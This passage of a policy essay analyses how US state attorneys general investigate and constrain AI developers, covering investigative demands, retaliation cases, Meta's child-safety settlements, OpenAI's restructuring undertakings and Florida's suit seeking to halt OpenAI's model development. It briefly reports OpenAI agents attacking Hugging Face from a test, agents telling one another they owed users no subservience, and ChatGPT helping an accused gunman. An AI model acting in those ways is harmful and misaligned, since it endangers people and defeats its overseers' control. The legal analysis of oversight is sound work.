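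Federal law sets a similarly low bar for agencies. In United States v. Morton Salt (1950), the Supreme Court said the Federal Trade Commission could investigate on mere suspicion that someone was breaking the law, or to make sure that nobody was. An agency's demand for information must still be within its authority, reasonably specific and relevant to the inquiry. A British safety inspector can also visit a workplace at a reasonable time without suspicion, so the two enforcers differ more in their powers during an investigation than in what they need to open one.

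A company that objects to a demand usually first tries to negotiate a narrower one with the office. If that fails, a recipient in Texas can ask a state court to change the demand or set it aside, or it can refuse to comply and wait for the office to sue. A judge then decides whether the recipient must comply, and disobeying the final order is contempt of court. Hiding or destroying documents to avoid complying is a crime.

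Lawyers call a demand of this kind "non-self-executing", because refusing it brings no penalty until a court has ordered compliance. An elected official therefore needs a judge's order to force a company to hand over its files, and a determined company can delay by refusing until then. In May 2024 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had to ask a court to make two plastics industry groups comply fully with his subpoenas.

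Most recipients of these demands hand over what the office wants, according to a 2025 brief to the Supreme Court by the Commonwealth of Massachusetts and 19 other jurisdictions, all with Democratic attorneys general. The brief calls the demands the "workhorses" of state investigations and gives examples from both parties. Florida's Republican attorney general had sent them to the gaming platform Roblox about child safety, to Robinhood about its advertising of cryptocurrency trading, and to two climate organisations in what he announced as an investigation into a "climate cartel". Attorneys general use the same power for ordinary consumer protection and for political campaigns, and it can be hard to tell from the demand alone which purpose the official has in mind.

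### Documents and live systems

If a developer promises in its safety framework that it tests AI agents in a sealed environment with no internet access, an attorney general could demand the environment's design documents, the engineers' messages about it and the results of the developer's own checks. In states that allow written questions, the office could also require the company to state under oath whether the seal had ever failed.

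This could produce a strong case. The messages might reveal that an engineer had warned managers about a gap, much as SeaWorld's incident reports recorded whales attacking without warning. A knowingly false answer under oath would be a serious offence. But the company might swear in good faith that the environment was sealed and be wrong. An inspector with a technical specialist could check by trying to reach an outside website from a terminal inside the environment.

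Logs, the automatic records of what a system has done, fall somewhere between the two. An attorney general can demand them because they are documents, but the office's lawyers have to know which logs exist and what to ask for, and the company then searches the logs itself and sends what it finds. An inspector could have the engineer who maintains the logs run a search on the spot and, if the result looked odd, ask for another.

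Demands are also slow. A typical one gives the recipient about 30 days to respond, and negotiation or a court case can add to that. By then a developer may have retrained the model or rebuilt the environment, leaving nothing to test. Once the state has sued, the ordinary rules of civil procedure let it ask to inspect and test the developer's property, but by then the developer knows what the state is looking for.

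An investigative demand is better than a visit for reconstructing the past, because it can cover several years of emails and a visit mostly shows what is there on the day. Attorneys general are not alone in having this power, as British inspectors can demand documents too.

An American AI inspector would have less freedom to enter a company's premises than a British one, because a developer could probably insist on a warrant, as employers can with OSHA. But a judge can grant the warrant without telling the company, so the inspector could still arrive before the company had time to hide or fix problems.

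### Media Matters and the Texas attorney general

On 16 November 2023 Media Matters, a left-leaning group in Washington that monitors the news media, reported that advertisements for large companies had appeared next to antisemitic posts on X, Elon Musk's social media platform. Musk promised a "thermonuclear lawsuit". X sued Media Matters on 20 November, and the same day the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, a Republican, announced an investigation of the group for possible fraud. His press release called it a "radical anti-free speech organization".

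Paxton's office then demanded a wide range of records, including the group's sources of funding for its work on X and its communications with advertisers. Media Matters, which had no significant ties to Texas, sued Paxton in federal court in Washington, claiming that he was retaliating against it for its journalism, which the First Amendment protects.

The trial judge blocked the demand in 2024 while the case continued, and the D.C. Circuit upheld that order on 30 May 2025. Media Matters staff had sworn that the investigation was already changing their work. Editors had declined to publish two articles by the reporter concerned, and the group had paused similar reporting on at least one other platform. The appeals court held that these were real injuries, so Media Matters could challenge the demand even though Paxton had not yet asked any court to enforce it.

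The decision is less useful to other targets than it looks, because Paxton had not disputed that the investigation was retaliatory. He did not argue until the appeal that a retaliatory investigation gives no grounds for a lawsuit, and the judges held that this was too late. Another attorney general would probably contest the motive and word any press release more carefully. The order is also preliminary, so it keeps the demand on hold but does not finally decide the case.

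Judge Karen Henderson agreed with the result but thought most of the injuries did not count. In her view Media Matters had censored itself out of fear of a demand that a Texas court might never enforce. She accepted only the injury that other groups had become reluctant to work with Media Matters, because it was not self-inflicted.

In November 2023, an adviser to Donald Trump pointed out on X that there were many conservative attorneys general. Andrew Bailey, Missouri's Republican attorney general, replied that his team was looking into the matter. He later sent Media Matters his own demand, and in August 2024 a federal judge blocked that one too.

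Courts protected Media Matters, but it had to fight two states at once, and its reporting suffered in the meantime. A large AI developer could easily pay for such a fight, but a small research group that had published an unwelcome evaluation of a model probably could not.

### Twitter, Google and the question of timing

Twitter had brought a similar claim against Paxton and lost. After Twitter banned Trump in January 2021, Paxton sent it a demand for material on how it moderated content (Willamette University, 2022). Twitter sued in California, alleging retaliation for its protected speech.

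The Ninth Circuit ruled against Twitter in 2022 because the demand had no force unless a Texas court enforced it, and the company had not shown in any detail that the investigation had affected what it published. The court did not decide whether Paxton had acted out of political hostility.

The judges in the Media Matters case disagreed about what this earlier ruling meant. The majority thought Twitter had lost because its evidence was vague, and contrasted that evidence with Media Matters' detailed sworn statements. Henderson thought Twitter had lost mainly because it could have ignored the demand without penalty, so any changes it made in response were voluntary.

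An older case, Google v. Hood (2016), was even less favorable to recipients. Google challenged a subpoena from Jim Hood, Mississippi's Democratic attorney general, and complained that the film industry had lobbied him to act. According to the law firm Troutman, the Fifth Circuit, which covers Mississippi, Louisiana and Texas, held that such a challenge is always premature until a state court has enforced the subpoena. A company's chance of having a federal judge hear its challenge therefore depended partly on where it sued.

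### Missouri's letters about chatbots

In July 2025 Bailey wrote to Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, accusing them of spreading "fake news", The Jerusalem Post reported. The Media Research Center, a conservative nonprofit, had asked six chatbots to rank the last five presidents from best to worst on antisemitism. Three put Trump last and one refused to answer.

In his letter to Microsoft, Bailey (2025) said the answers seemed to disregard "objective historical facts", and cited Trump's decision to move the American embassy to Jerusalem. He suggested that Microsoft might have broken Missouri's law against deceptive practices by misleading the state's consumers about its product. He also hinted that biased answers could cost the company its federal legal immunity as a neutral publisher. He wanted all documents on the "rationale, training data, weighting, or algorithmic design" that had led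 the chatbot to rank Trump unfavourably.

Bailey's letter asked for "voluntary compliance" and made no formal demand, so Microsoft could lawfully have ignored it and had nothing to challenge in court. A company that receives such a letter may still prefer to adjust its chatbot quietly, and neither a judge nor the public would find out.

Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* describes a contradiction. Republicans in Congress were pursuing many of the same companies for suppressing conservative views, while Bailey was in effect complaining that they had not censored their models enough.

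The letter shows poor technical judgement. A chatbot may answer the same question differently each time, so one response per chatbot is weak evidence of how any of them was designed. A ranking of presidents is also an opinion, which no test can show to be false. A technologist in Bailey's office could have told him both things. Yet an attorney general would have good reason to request much the same records on training data and design if a model had, for example, given someone instructions for a nerve agent.

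### First Choice and the way into federal court

The most important ruling on these demands came from a case against a Democratic attorney general, Matthew Platkin of New Jersey. First Choice is a religious nonprofit in the state that counsels pregnant women and does not provide abortions or refer women for them. In 2022 Platkin set up a "Reproductive Rights Strike Force", which warned the public that such groups gave out misleading information. His office had received no complaints about First Choice, but in 2023 it subpoenaed the group for 28 categories of documents, including the names, addresses, phone numbers and employers of many of its donors.

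Platkin said that the group's website, with its pictures of parents and babies, might lead donors to think it provided abortions, and that his office wanted to ask a sample of donors whether they had been misled. Protecting donors from fraud is a normal part of an attorney general's job. First Choice replied that donors would stop giving if a hostile official could learn who they were. Newsday reported that the American Civil Liberties Union, which supports abortion rights, sided with First Choice on the donor subpoenas.

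The lower federal courts dismissed the case because no state court had yet made First Choice give up the donors' names. On 29 April 2026 the Supreme Court unanimously reversed them in *First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport*. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that a demand for private information about donors discourages people from associating with a group as soon as an official makes it, and for as long as it remains outstanding. First Choice had therefore already been injured and could sue at once. A promise to keep the names confidential would not remove the injury, because donors might fear the attorney general as much as the public. The subpoena's exemption for people who gave through one particular webpage did not remove it either. According to the Iowa Legislative Services Agency's *United States Supreme Court Decision*, the court had to decide only whether the attorney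 general had burdened the group's rights, not how badly.

The court decided only that First Choice could bring its case, not whether New Jersey may have the donors' names or whether Platkin had acted out of hostility to the group's views. Lawyers for First Choice, quoted by the conservative website Townhall, said that the day after the ruling, Platkin's successor, Jennifer Davenport, asked the state court to enforce the subpoena. In June, more than two and a half years after the subpoena was issued, First Choice again asked the federal trial court to block it, according to Bloomberg Government's *NJ Pregnancy Center Renews Subpoena Fight Post SCOTUS Ruling* (2026).

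The Massachusetts brief had warned that immediate federal challenges would make investigations slow and expensive, and had argued that state judges can handle constitutional objections. The Supreme Court relied on section 1983, a federal civil rights law that lets people sue state officials in federal court for violating their constitutional rights, and did not question the state judges' ability. Sidley's *Supreme Court's First Choice Decision May Expand Federal Court Options*, a law firm's note, explains that if recipients had to go to state court first, a loss there might also have prevented them from raising the same point in federal court later.

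The ruling probably has a modest effect on AI developers. Sidley regards it as narrow and expects it to help most where a demand covers donors, members, political allies or plans for advocacy. A trade association of AI companies could probably go straight to federal court over a demand for its lobbying strategy. A developer facing a demand for the results of a model's cybersecurity tests would have to identify some other constitutional injury or argue its case in state court, because handing over the results would not discourage anyone from joining or supporting a cause.

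An attorney general who wants to avoid lengthy federal litigation should therefore ask for safety records and not ask about the company's politics. That seems a good incentive. The ruling offers less protection against an attorney general who picks a target for political reasons but asks only for technical documents, because the target would have to prove the motive.

### Ambition, party and money

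An attorney general who hopes for higher office has several recent examples to follow. Bailey's two predecessors in Missouri, Josh Hawley and Eric Schmitt, went from the office to the US Senate. Bailey was appointed attorney general and later won election. The Trump administration named him co-deputy director of the FBI in August 2025, the month after his letters about chatbots, though this does not prove that he wrote them to get the job. Paxton entered the 2026 Senate race. Among Democrats, Maura Healey of Massachusetts, Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania and Bob Ferguson of Washington moved from attorney general to governor between 2023 and 2025.

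Partisanship is clearest when states jointly sue the federal government. Paul Nolette, a political scientist who keeps a database of these suits, has counted roughly 80 in the eight years of the Obama administration and roughly 160 in the four years of Trump's first term. Attorneys general from the party out of power brought most of them. Suits against companies follow party lines less closely. The attorneys general of 46 states, from both parties, signed the main tobacco settlement in 1998. A joint action against an AI developer would therefore not necessarily be partisan.

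Campaign money can, conversely, persuade an attorney general to do nothing. In 2014 the New York Times described how the makers of 5-Hour Energy, a caffeinated drink, responded when more than 30 states investigated their advertising. A lawyer for the company approached Missouri's attorney general, the Democrat Chris Koster, at a party fundraising event in California. The lawyer's firm had given thousands of dollars to Koster's campaigns. Koster said he had not known about the investigation. By the end of the weekend he had told his staff to withdraw from it.

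One episode doesn't show how often this happens, and Koster may have had other reasons, but it does show that few checks prevent it. An inspector who dropped a case after meeting a company's lawyer at a party would have to explain the decision to a manager and, under HSE's model, record a reason for departing from the expected action. An attorney general has no manager and can usually drop an investigation without publishing a reason.

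### The case for elected enforcers

In the 5-Hour Energy case, Washington's attorney general stayed in the investigation, sued and won about $4.3m in penalties and costs in 2017. The company could not end the matter by winning over one official, as it might have done with a single national regulator. When the Minerals Management Service was lenient with offshore drillers in the Gulf, no other inspectorate existed to take over.

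Having many enforcers protects the public better than it protects companies. One hostile attorney general is enough to start an investigation, and a friendly one in another state cannot stop it. The public's protection is weaker under the new frontier AI laws than under general consumer law. If California's attorney general stopped enforcing SB 53, another state could still sue under its own consumer protection law, but it could not collect SB 53's penalties for a broken promise about catastrophic risk.

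Elections also provide accountability. Voters can remove an attorney general who harasses critics or ignores a danger, but they cannot remove HSE's board or inspectors. They can do so only if they notice, however, and investigative demands are often confidential. In a state that one party dominates, voters may also reward an attack on an organisation they dislike. Paxton gave interviews about his investigation of Media Matters.

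Courts offer a more reliable check. If a company refuses a demand, the attorney general must justify it to a judge, and an attorney general who sues must produce evidence that the company can contest. But judges see only the disputes that recipients bring to them, so they will not see a letter that a company obeys or an investigation that an attorney general never opens.

Appointed regulators face these temptations too. In May 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, whose chairman Trump had chosen, sent Media Matters its own broad demand, which covered even editorial decisions. A federal judge, Sparkle Sooknanan, blocked it and called the case a "straightforward First Amendment violation", according to the ACLU of D.C.'s *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission*. In NRA v. Vullo (2024) the Supreme Court unanimously allowed the National Rifle Association to sue a former head of New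 York's Department of Financial Services for allegedly pressing insurers to cut ties with the gun lobby. The same department will house the state's AI office.

If misused, an inspectorate's powers would do more damage than an attorney general's, because an official who can stop a company's work can hurt it without winning a lawsuit. Britain limits this danger by forbidding ministers to direct HSE in a particular case and by letting companies appeal to a tribunal. If an American state put an AI inspectorate under its governor's control without either protection, the inspectorate could be more political than the state's attorney general.

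## Settlements with Meta and OpenAI as rules for an industry

A consent order, the binding settlement that ends many suits by attorneys general, applies only to the company that agreed to it, but most of an industry may end up following its terms even though no legislature has voted on them. Suppose an AI developer settles a case by agreeing to keep its test systems off the internet. A judge signs the agreement, so breaking it is contempt of court, and an outside monitor checks that the systems stay disconnected. Competitors' lawyers read the order, conclude that the state would expect the same of their clients, and advise them to disconnect their own test systems.

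### Settlements that work like case law

Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog, two American law professors, described this process in *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy* (2014). Since the late 1990s the Federal Trade Commission had pursued companies over their handling of personal data. Nearly all the cases had ended in settlements, so judges had written very little about what the law required. But the Commission published its complaints and orders, and companies' lawyers studied them as they would court judgments, to learn what the Commission would accept. Solove and Hartzog concluded that the settlements worked like common law, the rules that judges build up case by case.

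They also found that the Commission's demands grew over time. It first pursued companies that had broken their own privacy policies, and later faulted companies for falling short of basic standards, such as reasonable data security. California's SB 53 mostly makes developers keep their own promises, but attorneys general who enforce it might also try to hold developers to standards beyond those promises.

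The main objection to these rules is that they are made without public comment or judicial reasoning. An agency making a rule usually publishes a draft, considers comments and defends the result if someone sues. Two parties negotiate a settlement, and one of them may agree to a term mainly to end the case. The Commission invites comments on its own consent orders only after it has agreed the terms with the company. A judge reviewing a settlement considers whether it is fair and lawful, without deciding whether the government would have won.

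Solove and Hartzog were probably right about how companies behave. But a court judgment comes with reasons, which help a later judge decide how widely it applies. A company reading a competitor's settlement often can't tell whether a term reflects evidence about harm or a compromise.

### Facebook's orders of 2012 and 2019

In 2011 the Commission accused Facebook of deceiving users about who could see their information, and finalised the resulting settlement in August 2012. Facebook had to get users' consent before sharing their data more widely than their settings allowed. It also had to run a privacy programme and hire an independent assessor to check it every two years for 20 years.

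Facebook hired the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers, whose report on the two years to February 2017 found that Facebook's privacy controls were working effectively. During that period, Facebook had learned that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on Facebook users through a personality quiz app. Journalists revealed the scale of this to the public in March 2018, and Facebook later estimated that it affected up to 87 million people.

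In July 2019 the Commission announced a second settlement, in which Facebook agreed to pay $5bn for violating the first. Facebook also had to set up a privacy committee of independent directors on its board, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had to certify compliance personally. The new order required the assessor to gather evidence and run tests instead of relying mainly on what managers said, which suggests the Commission thought earlier assessments had relied too much on managers' statements.

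In May 2023 the Commission alleged that the company, by then called Meta, had violated this order too. Meta disputed the allegation. The Commission said the assessor had found gaps and weaknesses in the privacy programme. The stricter monitoring seems to have worked better, since this time the assessor found the problems. But nearly four years after announcing the second settlement, the Commission was still trying to get the programme fixed.

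### The states' settlement with Meta

On 26 August 2026 Meta settled with almost every state over harm to children and teenagers. The states alleged that it had designed Facebook and Instagram to be addictive to children, hidden what it knew about the risks, and illegally collected data on children under 13. Meta denied the allegations and admitted no liability.

The main agreement covers 47 states, the District of Columbia and three US territories, and is worth up to $17.1bn. Texas made a separate deal for over $1bn, which brings the total to the reported $18bn (JURIST, *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use*, 2026). Both Republican and Democratic attorneys general signed.

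Florida and New Mexico did not join the Meta settlement. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, thought it too weak and called the payouts "peanuts", according to Arab News' *Meta reaches landmark $18 billion settlement with US states*. New Mexico had already won at trial, and its attorney general, Raúl Torrez, said the settlement left out child protections he had obtained in that case (Gioino, 2026, *Meta's $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections*).

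Meta's guaranteed payments total about $12.2bn over ten years, according to the law firm Hunton's note *Court Approves Meta Settlement With 29 States* (2026). That averages $1.2bn a year, or 0.6% of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201bn. The changes to Meta's products are likely to matter more than the payments.

The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the main changes. By default, users under 18 get two hours a day and no access between midnight and 6am, and only a parent can lift these limits. Meta must silence notifications at night and during school hours, hide like counts, and ban filters that imitate cosmetic surgery. It must also answer 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours. The Massachusetts Attorney General's *AG Campbell Reaches Landmark Settlement With Meta* (2026) also lists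 private accounts by default and enforced pauses, starting after 15 minutes of continuous use.

Meta also has to identify which users are under 18 and which are under 13 and should not be on its platforms. It has a year to build a system that does this with a "high level of accuracy" and without requiring identity documents.

Meta and a committee of the states will jointly choose an independent auditor, and Meta must give it broad access to its information. The auditor will check and report on Meta's compliance, publish summaries and review Meta's plans for correcting serious gaps. EPIC, the civil liberties group, says the auditing lasts five years. Hunton describes a ten-year framework whose first phase, which includes these time limits, also lasts five years, so the auditing may end halfway through the framework.

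The injunction also bars Meta from making misleading statements about its safety features. At trial, the states confronted Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, for publicly promoting a feature called "Take a Break". An internal document showed that 1.8% of teenagers used it. If Meta now exaggerates such a feature, the attorneys general can enforce the injunction without proving a separate breach of consumer law, as National Law Review's *Meta Settles Multistate Child Safety and Privacy Litigation* (2026) points out. An AI developer under a similar injunction would have to be careful about every claim it made about its safeguards.

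### How long it took, and who examined the terms

The nationwide investigation began in 2021, and the states filed the federal suit on 24 October 2023. They got a binding order about two years and ten months later. PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) reports that the order gives Meta six months to make the product changes, so a child who was 13 when the states sued will be at least 16 by the deadline.

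Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers approved the agreement on the day the parties filed it. She first held a hearing and pressed the lawyers on the details, according to *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* (Atkins, 2026). But competitors, parents and teenagers had no chance to comment on the final terms before they became binding. The settlement ended the trial before its fifth day, so no court weighed the evidence for a limit of two hours rather than one or three.

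Section 230, a 1996 federal law, protects online platforms from liability for what their users post. In April 2026 the highest court in Massachusetts ruled that the law does not automatically protect a company from claims about the design of its own product. The state's attorney general, Andrea Joy Campbell, says this ruling helped lead to the settlement.

### Terms that depend on rivals

Unlike most settlements, Meta's settlement with the states specifically invites competitors to follow it. Some of its terms tighten if YouTube, TikTok and Snap accept similar ones, according to WYSO's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026).

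| Term | Meta alone | If rivals accept similar terms |
|---|---|---|
| Default daily limit for under-18s | 2 hours | 1 hour |
| Default night block | Midnight to 6am | 10pm to 7am |
| Meta's total payment | About $12.2bn | Up to $17.1bn |

Meta has a commercial reason to want other platforms to follow the same rules. If it alone locks teenagers out after two hours, they can switch to TikTok. Its chief legal officer, C.J. Mahoney, said the plan's success "depends on all other social media platforms following Meta's lead", even though it could cost Meta nearly $5bn more if they do.

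Meta's rivals have less reason to agree to the same terms. According to EPIC, the extra money depends on TikTok and YouTube making payments of their own. ComplexDiscovery's *The Meta settlement built an age assurance architecture* notes that a company that only copies Meta's age checks would not receive the legal release Meta got for them. The order also states that it does not establish a standard of care, which makes it harder for someone suing TikTok to argue that a reasonable company would do what Meta now does. Lawyers may study the terms closely, but they have some good reasons to advise waiting.

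Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, argues that only Congress can make such protections permanent and apply them to every platform. She is right that a settlement cannot do this, but it can give legislators an example to copy if the auditor's reports show that the limits help.

### New Mexico's verdicts

New Mexico's case against Meta went to judgment in two phases. In March 2026 a jury found that Meta had misled the public about the risks to children on its platforms and ordered it to pay $375m. On 6 August Judge Bryan Biedscheid, sitting without a jury, ruled that Meta had also created a public nuisance. Public nuisance is an old legal wrong that covers unreasonable interference with a right or interest of the community, and public lawyers can ask a court to end it. The judge ordered Meta to pay another $567m towards repairing the harm, bringing the total to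 $942m.

He also ordered changes to Meta's conduct, including limits on how chatbots interact with children, a cap on hours for users under 17 and better handling of reports of child sexual abuse, according to WTOP News' *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026). Limits on chatbots do not appear in the California or Massachusetts summaries of the states' settlement.

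But Biedscheid thought the law prevented him from going further. KANW's *New Mexico attorney general lauds 'historic' victory over Meta despite antiquated laws* (2026) reports that he cited Section 230 and the First Amendment as reasons he could not order changes to Meta's algorithm, endless scrolling or autoplay. A federal law on children's privacy also stopped him from imposing stricter age checks for young children.

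Three weeks later Meta agreed with the other states to let teenagers choose a feed without a personalised algorithm, and to prompt them to turn off autoplay. A company can consent to terms that a judge would refuse to impose. A Utah law that would require age checks to be 95% accurate is on hold while a trade group challenges it in court, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*, but Meta's own age-check duties took effect without a ruling on whether a state could have imposed them. Settlements are therefore useful where the law is unclear, but they can also spread a legally doubtful rule because each company finds it cheaper to agree than to fight.

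New Mexico had asked for an independent monitor, but the order requires Meta to report on its own progress every six months for five years, according to KANW's *New Mexico judge orders Meta to pay $567M* (2026). Meta said it would appeal, and Torrez expected the appeal to take months or even years. The other states settled, giving up some of what a trial might have won them in exchange for an order that Meta will not appeal.

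In a separate New Mexico case, a jury found that Meta had misled Facebook users about matters including their data, misinformation and hate speech. It counted 43,899,720 violations, which at up to $5,000 each made the maximum penalty $219bn. On 21 October 2026 Judge Francis Mathew ordered Meta to pay $25bn, with 15% annual interest until it pays (Hendricks, 2026, *'No corporation is too powerful'*). New Mexico, a state of about two million people, was awarded more than 47 other states had together accepted, though the cases concerned different conduct. SB 53 leaves open how violations are counted, so penalties under it could depend just as heavily on the judge.

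### OpenAI's undertakings to Delaware and California

The attorneys general of Delaware and California had leverage over OpenAI without suing it. OpenAI began as a charity, registered in Delaware and based in California, and attorneys general protect charitable assets. In October 2025 OpenAI wanted to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company with a public purpose as well as a duty to its investors. The nonprofit would keep control, according to the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that follows the restructuring, counts 20 concessions that Kathy Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California secured in return for not objecting.

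Several terms of the OpenAI settlement concern who makes decisions about safety. The nonprofit alone appoints and removes the corporation's directors, who may not consider stockholders' financial interests when deciding safety and security matters. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports that the nonprofit also keeps OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which can require safeguards and halt the release of a model.

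To give the committee some independence, at least two of the nonprofit's directors, including the committee's chair, had to be off the corporation's board within a year, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The other nonprofit directors can sit on both boards. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chaired the committee when OpenAI gave the undertakings. The Associated Press reported that he could observe the corporation's board meetings and see the information it received about AI safety.

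The officials' own access is narrower. Jennings is entitled to advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance, but she would learn little about whether the next model is dangerous from being told that a director is leaving. Mondaq's *CA and DE AGs secure safety and oversight commitments* notes that the nonprofit keeps its access to OpenAI's research, but neither attorney general appears to have obtained a right to test a model.

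Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called the outcome a "substantial improvement" on the original plan, though still contrary to the company's charitable mission. The group thinks the most important concession is the rule against weighing stockholders' interests. That rule would be hard to enforce, because a director who wanted to release a model early for the revenue could say, sincerely or not, that it was safe enough.

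In July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and California has since sued over the attack. It is not publicly clear whether the committee used its powers then or in OpenAI's other incidents that year. Halting a release would not have prevented the attack, because the agents were in one of OpenAI's own tests. The committee's power to require safeguards might have helped, but only if someone had told the committee about the weakness beforehand.

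The undertakings are also weaker than a consent order because no court made them binding. An attorney general who believed OpenAI had broken them would probably have to sue and win before a judge could hold the company in contempt. Rivals have little reason to copy the undertakings, because a developer that was never a charity doesn't need an attorney general's approval to raise money from investors.

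### Writing engineering into an order

A consent order must be precise enough for a judge to tell when a company has broken it. In 2018 a federal appeals court struck down a Federal Trade Commission order against LabMD, a medical laboratory, because the order required reasonable data security without specifying what the company had to do. LabMD had fought the case, but a vague settlement would be just as hard to enforce. A state therefore can't copy a general safety duty into an order and expect a court to punish breaches.

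Meta's time limits are easy to specify and check. An investigator could open a teenager's account, use it for two hours and see whether the app stops working. Checking whether Meta answers 90% of reports in six hours takes more work, since the auditor needs the complete records and must make sure that automatic replies aren't counted as answers. Age checks are even harder to test. The auditor needs a large sample of users whose real ages are known, and the system may do well on that sample but badly on children who are trying to fool it. New York's rules require platforms to detect such attempts with 98% accuracy, but someone still has to design a test to measure this.

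An order against a frontier developer could specify some engineering in the same way. It could require the company to cut off internet access during certain tests, keep complete logs of what its agents do, or have two people approve any change to the controls. An engineer with access could check each of these. An order that the model must not deceive its developers would be much harder to check. The state could specify the tests and who runs them, but a model that passes every test may behave differently elsewhere.

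Attorneys general have few people who could write such terms. Massachusetts names 24 staff who worked on its Meta case, and one of them is titled technologist. The states also relied on people who knew the company, such as Arturo Béjar, a former Facebook engineering director, who testified that young users had harmful experiences far more often than Meta disclosed. An outside auditor paid for by the company can supply some of the missing skill. But the state needs at least a few engineers of its own to choose the auditor and notice when a report leaves out the difficult question. Nobody noticed this in time in Facebook's first assessments.

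The terms would also go out of date. Meta's order is meant to last ten years, but a test of frontier models written into an order in 2026 might be useless by 2028. An order could instead let the auditor update the tests each year, with quick review by a judge if the company objected. Without such a provision, changing an order can lead to a long dispute. When the Commission tried to tighten Facebook's order in 2023, Meta sued to stop it.

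## Florida and eight other states against OpenAI

If a company won't agree to a change, an attorney general has to persuade a judge to order it. On 28 September 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a state court in Highlands County to stop OpenAI from developing new AI models unless independent outsiders approved its safeguards. The order would work much like a British prohibition notice, except that a judge would issue it. By early December the judge had apparently not ruled.

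### From a criminal inquiry to a civil suit

On 17 April 2025 a gunman killed two people and injured six others at Florida State University. Prosecutors later read the messages that Phoenix Ikner, the accused gunman, had exchanged with ChatGPT. *OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation*, a lawyer's newsletter by theinnovationattorney, reports that he asked about guns, ammunition, and when and where the campus would be busiest, and that ChatGPT answered. In April 2026 Uthmeier opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI, on the theory that prosecutors could charge a person who gave such answers with aiding the crime.

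Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development* reports that OpenAI replied that ChatGPT "is not responsible for this terrible crime". Aiding a crime normally requires an intention to help, so prosecutors would have to find that someone at OpenAI intended to help. In September Uthmeier called for a new law with criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots engage in criminal activity, so he may doubt that existing law is enough.

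On 1 June Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, and it also sued the chief executive, Sam Altman, personally. The suit is civil, so Florida does not have to prove criminal intent. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) has ten counts, including breaches of the state's consumer protection act, negligence, defective design, failure to warn and public nuisance. Florida accuses OpenAI of telling parents that ChatGPT was safe while the chatbot encouraged some users towards suicide and violence. The state is seeking damages, and up to $10,000 for each willful breach of the consumer protection act.

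The negligence count comes close to asserting a general safety duty. Florida alleges that OpenAI had to take "all reasonable precautions" to make ChatGPT safe, and that it failed to test the product adequately. This duty comes from the common law rather than a Florida statute on AI, so Florida is asking a jury to apply something like the duty of care in the bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024. The jurors would have to decide how much testing was enough without a settled standard.

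Florida's complaint is vague about what OpenAI should have done instead. It suggests designing ChatGPT without "the harm-causing features", listening to the company's own scientists and keeping its safety research teams. The first suggestion describes a result but not how an engineer would achieve it. In the SeaWorld case, by contrast, OSHA could point to barriers and minimum distances that SeaWorld already used with one whale.

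The case then went to federal court and back. A defendant can move a state case to federal court if it raises a claim under federal law, and Florida had cited the federal rules on children's online privacy as evidence that OpenAI's data collection was unfair. But Florida had also stated in its complaint that it was making no federal claims. Dickerson reported in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (2026) on 14 September, 15 weeks after the suit was filed, that a federal judge in Fort Pierce had returned the case to the state court.

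### The motion to stop development

Two weeks later Uthmeier asked for six temporary orders, according to WPTV's *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (2026). Five concern ChatGPT. They would require OpenAI to stop offering it to minors in Florida, stop collecting data from children under 13 without a parent's consent, and warn users of the risks at every login. OpenAI would also have to stop the chatbot from prolonging conversations and from presenting itself as human, even by using the word "I". The sixth would bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards and approval.

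OpenAI had announced three days earlier that it was pausing training of its most capable models, so the order might have changed little at first. But the company planned to resume once it was confident in its additional safeguards, whereas Florida's order would also require an outsider to be satisfied.

A party seeking a temporary injunction normally has to show that it will probably win at trial, that it would suffer irreparable harm without the order, that money could not make up for the harm, and that the order would serve the public interest. Uthmeier argues that Florida need only show a substantial likelihood of success, because the state's consumer protection act expressly allows injunctions. If the judge agrees, Florida will not have to prove separately that OpenAI's next model threatens irreparable harm.

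This shortcut may not get Florida everything it wants. If the judge finds that OpenAI probably misled parents by calling ChatGPT safe, the obvious remedy is to order the company to stop saying so. That finding would not easily justify a ban on training. The negligence and nuisance counts fit a ban better, but they do not rest on the consumer protection act, so the state might have to meet the ordinary test for them.

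OpenAI can also object that the original complaint did not ask for a halt to development. Florida filed it before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and asked the court to stop unlawful practices "in the State of Florida". The state could reply that it had already asked, in its nuisance count, for an order to "halt the threat of future harm".

Much of Uthmeier's evidence about the danger comes from OpenAI's own disclosures and from people who know the company. His motion quotes Paul Christiano, who recently joined OpenAI's board, as writing that he does not think the company is on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. Christiano's background in alignment research gives his view weight. The motion also cites weaker evidence, such as messages in which agents told one another that they felt "no obligation to be subservient to users". A model can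 produce such a sentence for many reasons, so an engineer would want to know what prompted it before treating it as a sign of what the agents would do.

### Approval without a regulator

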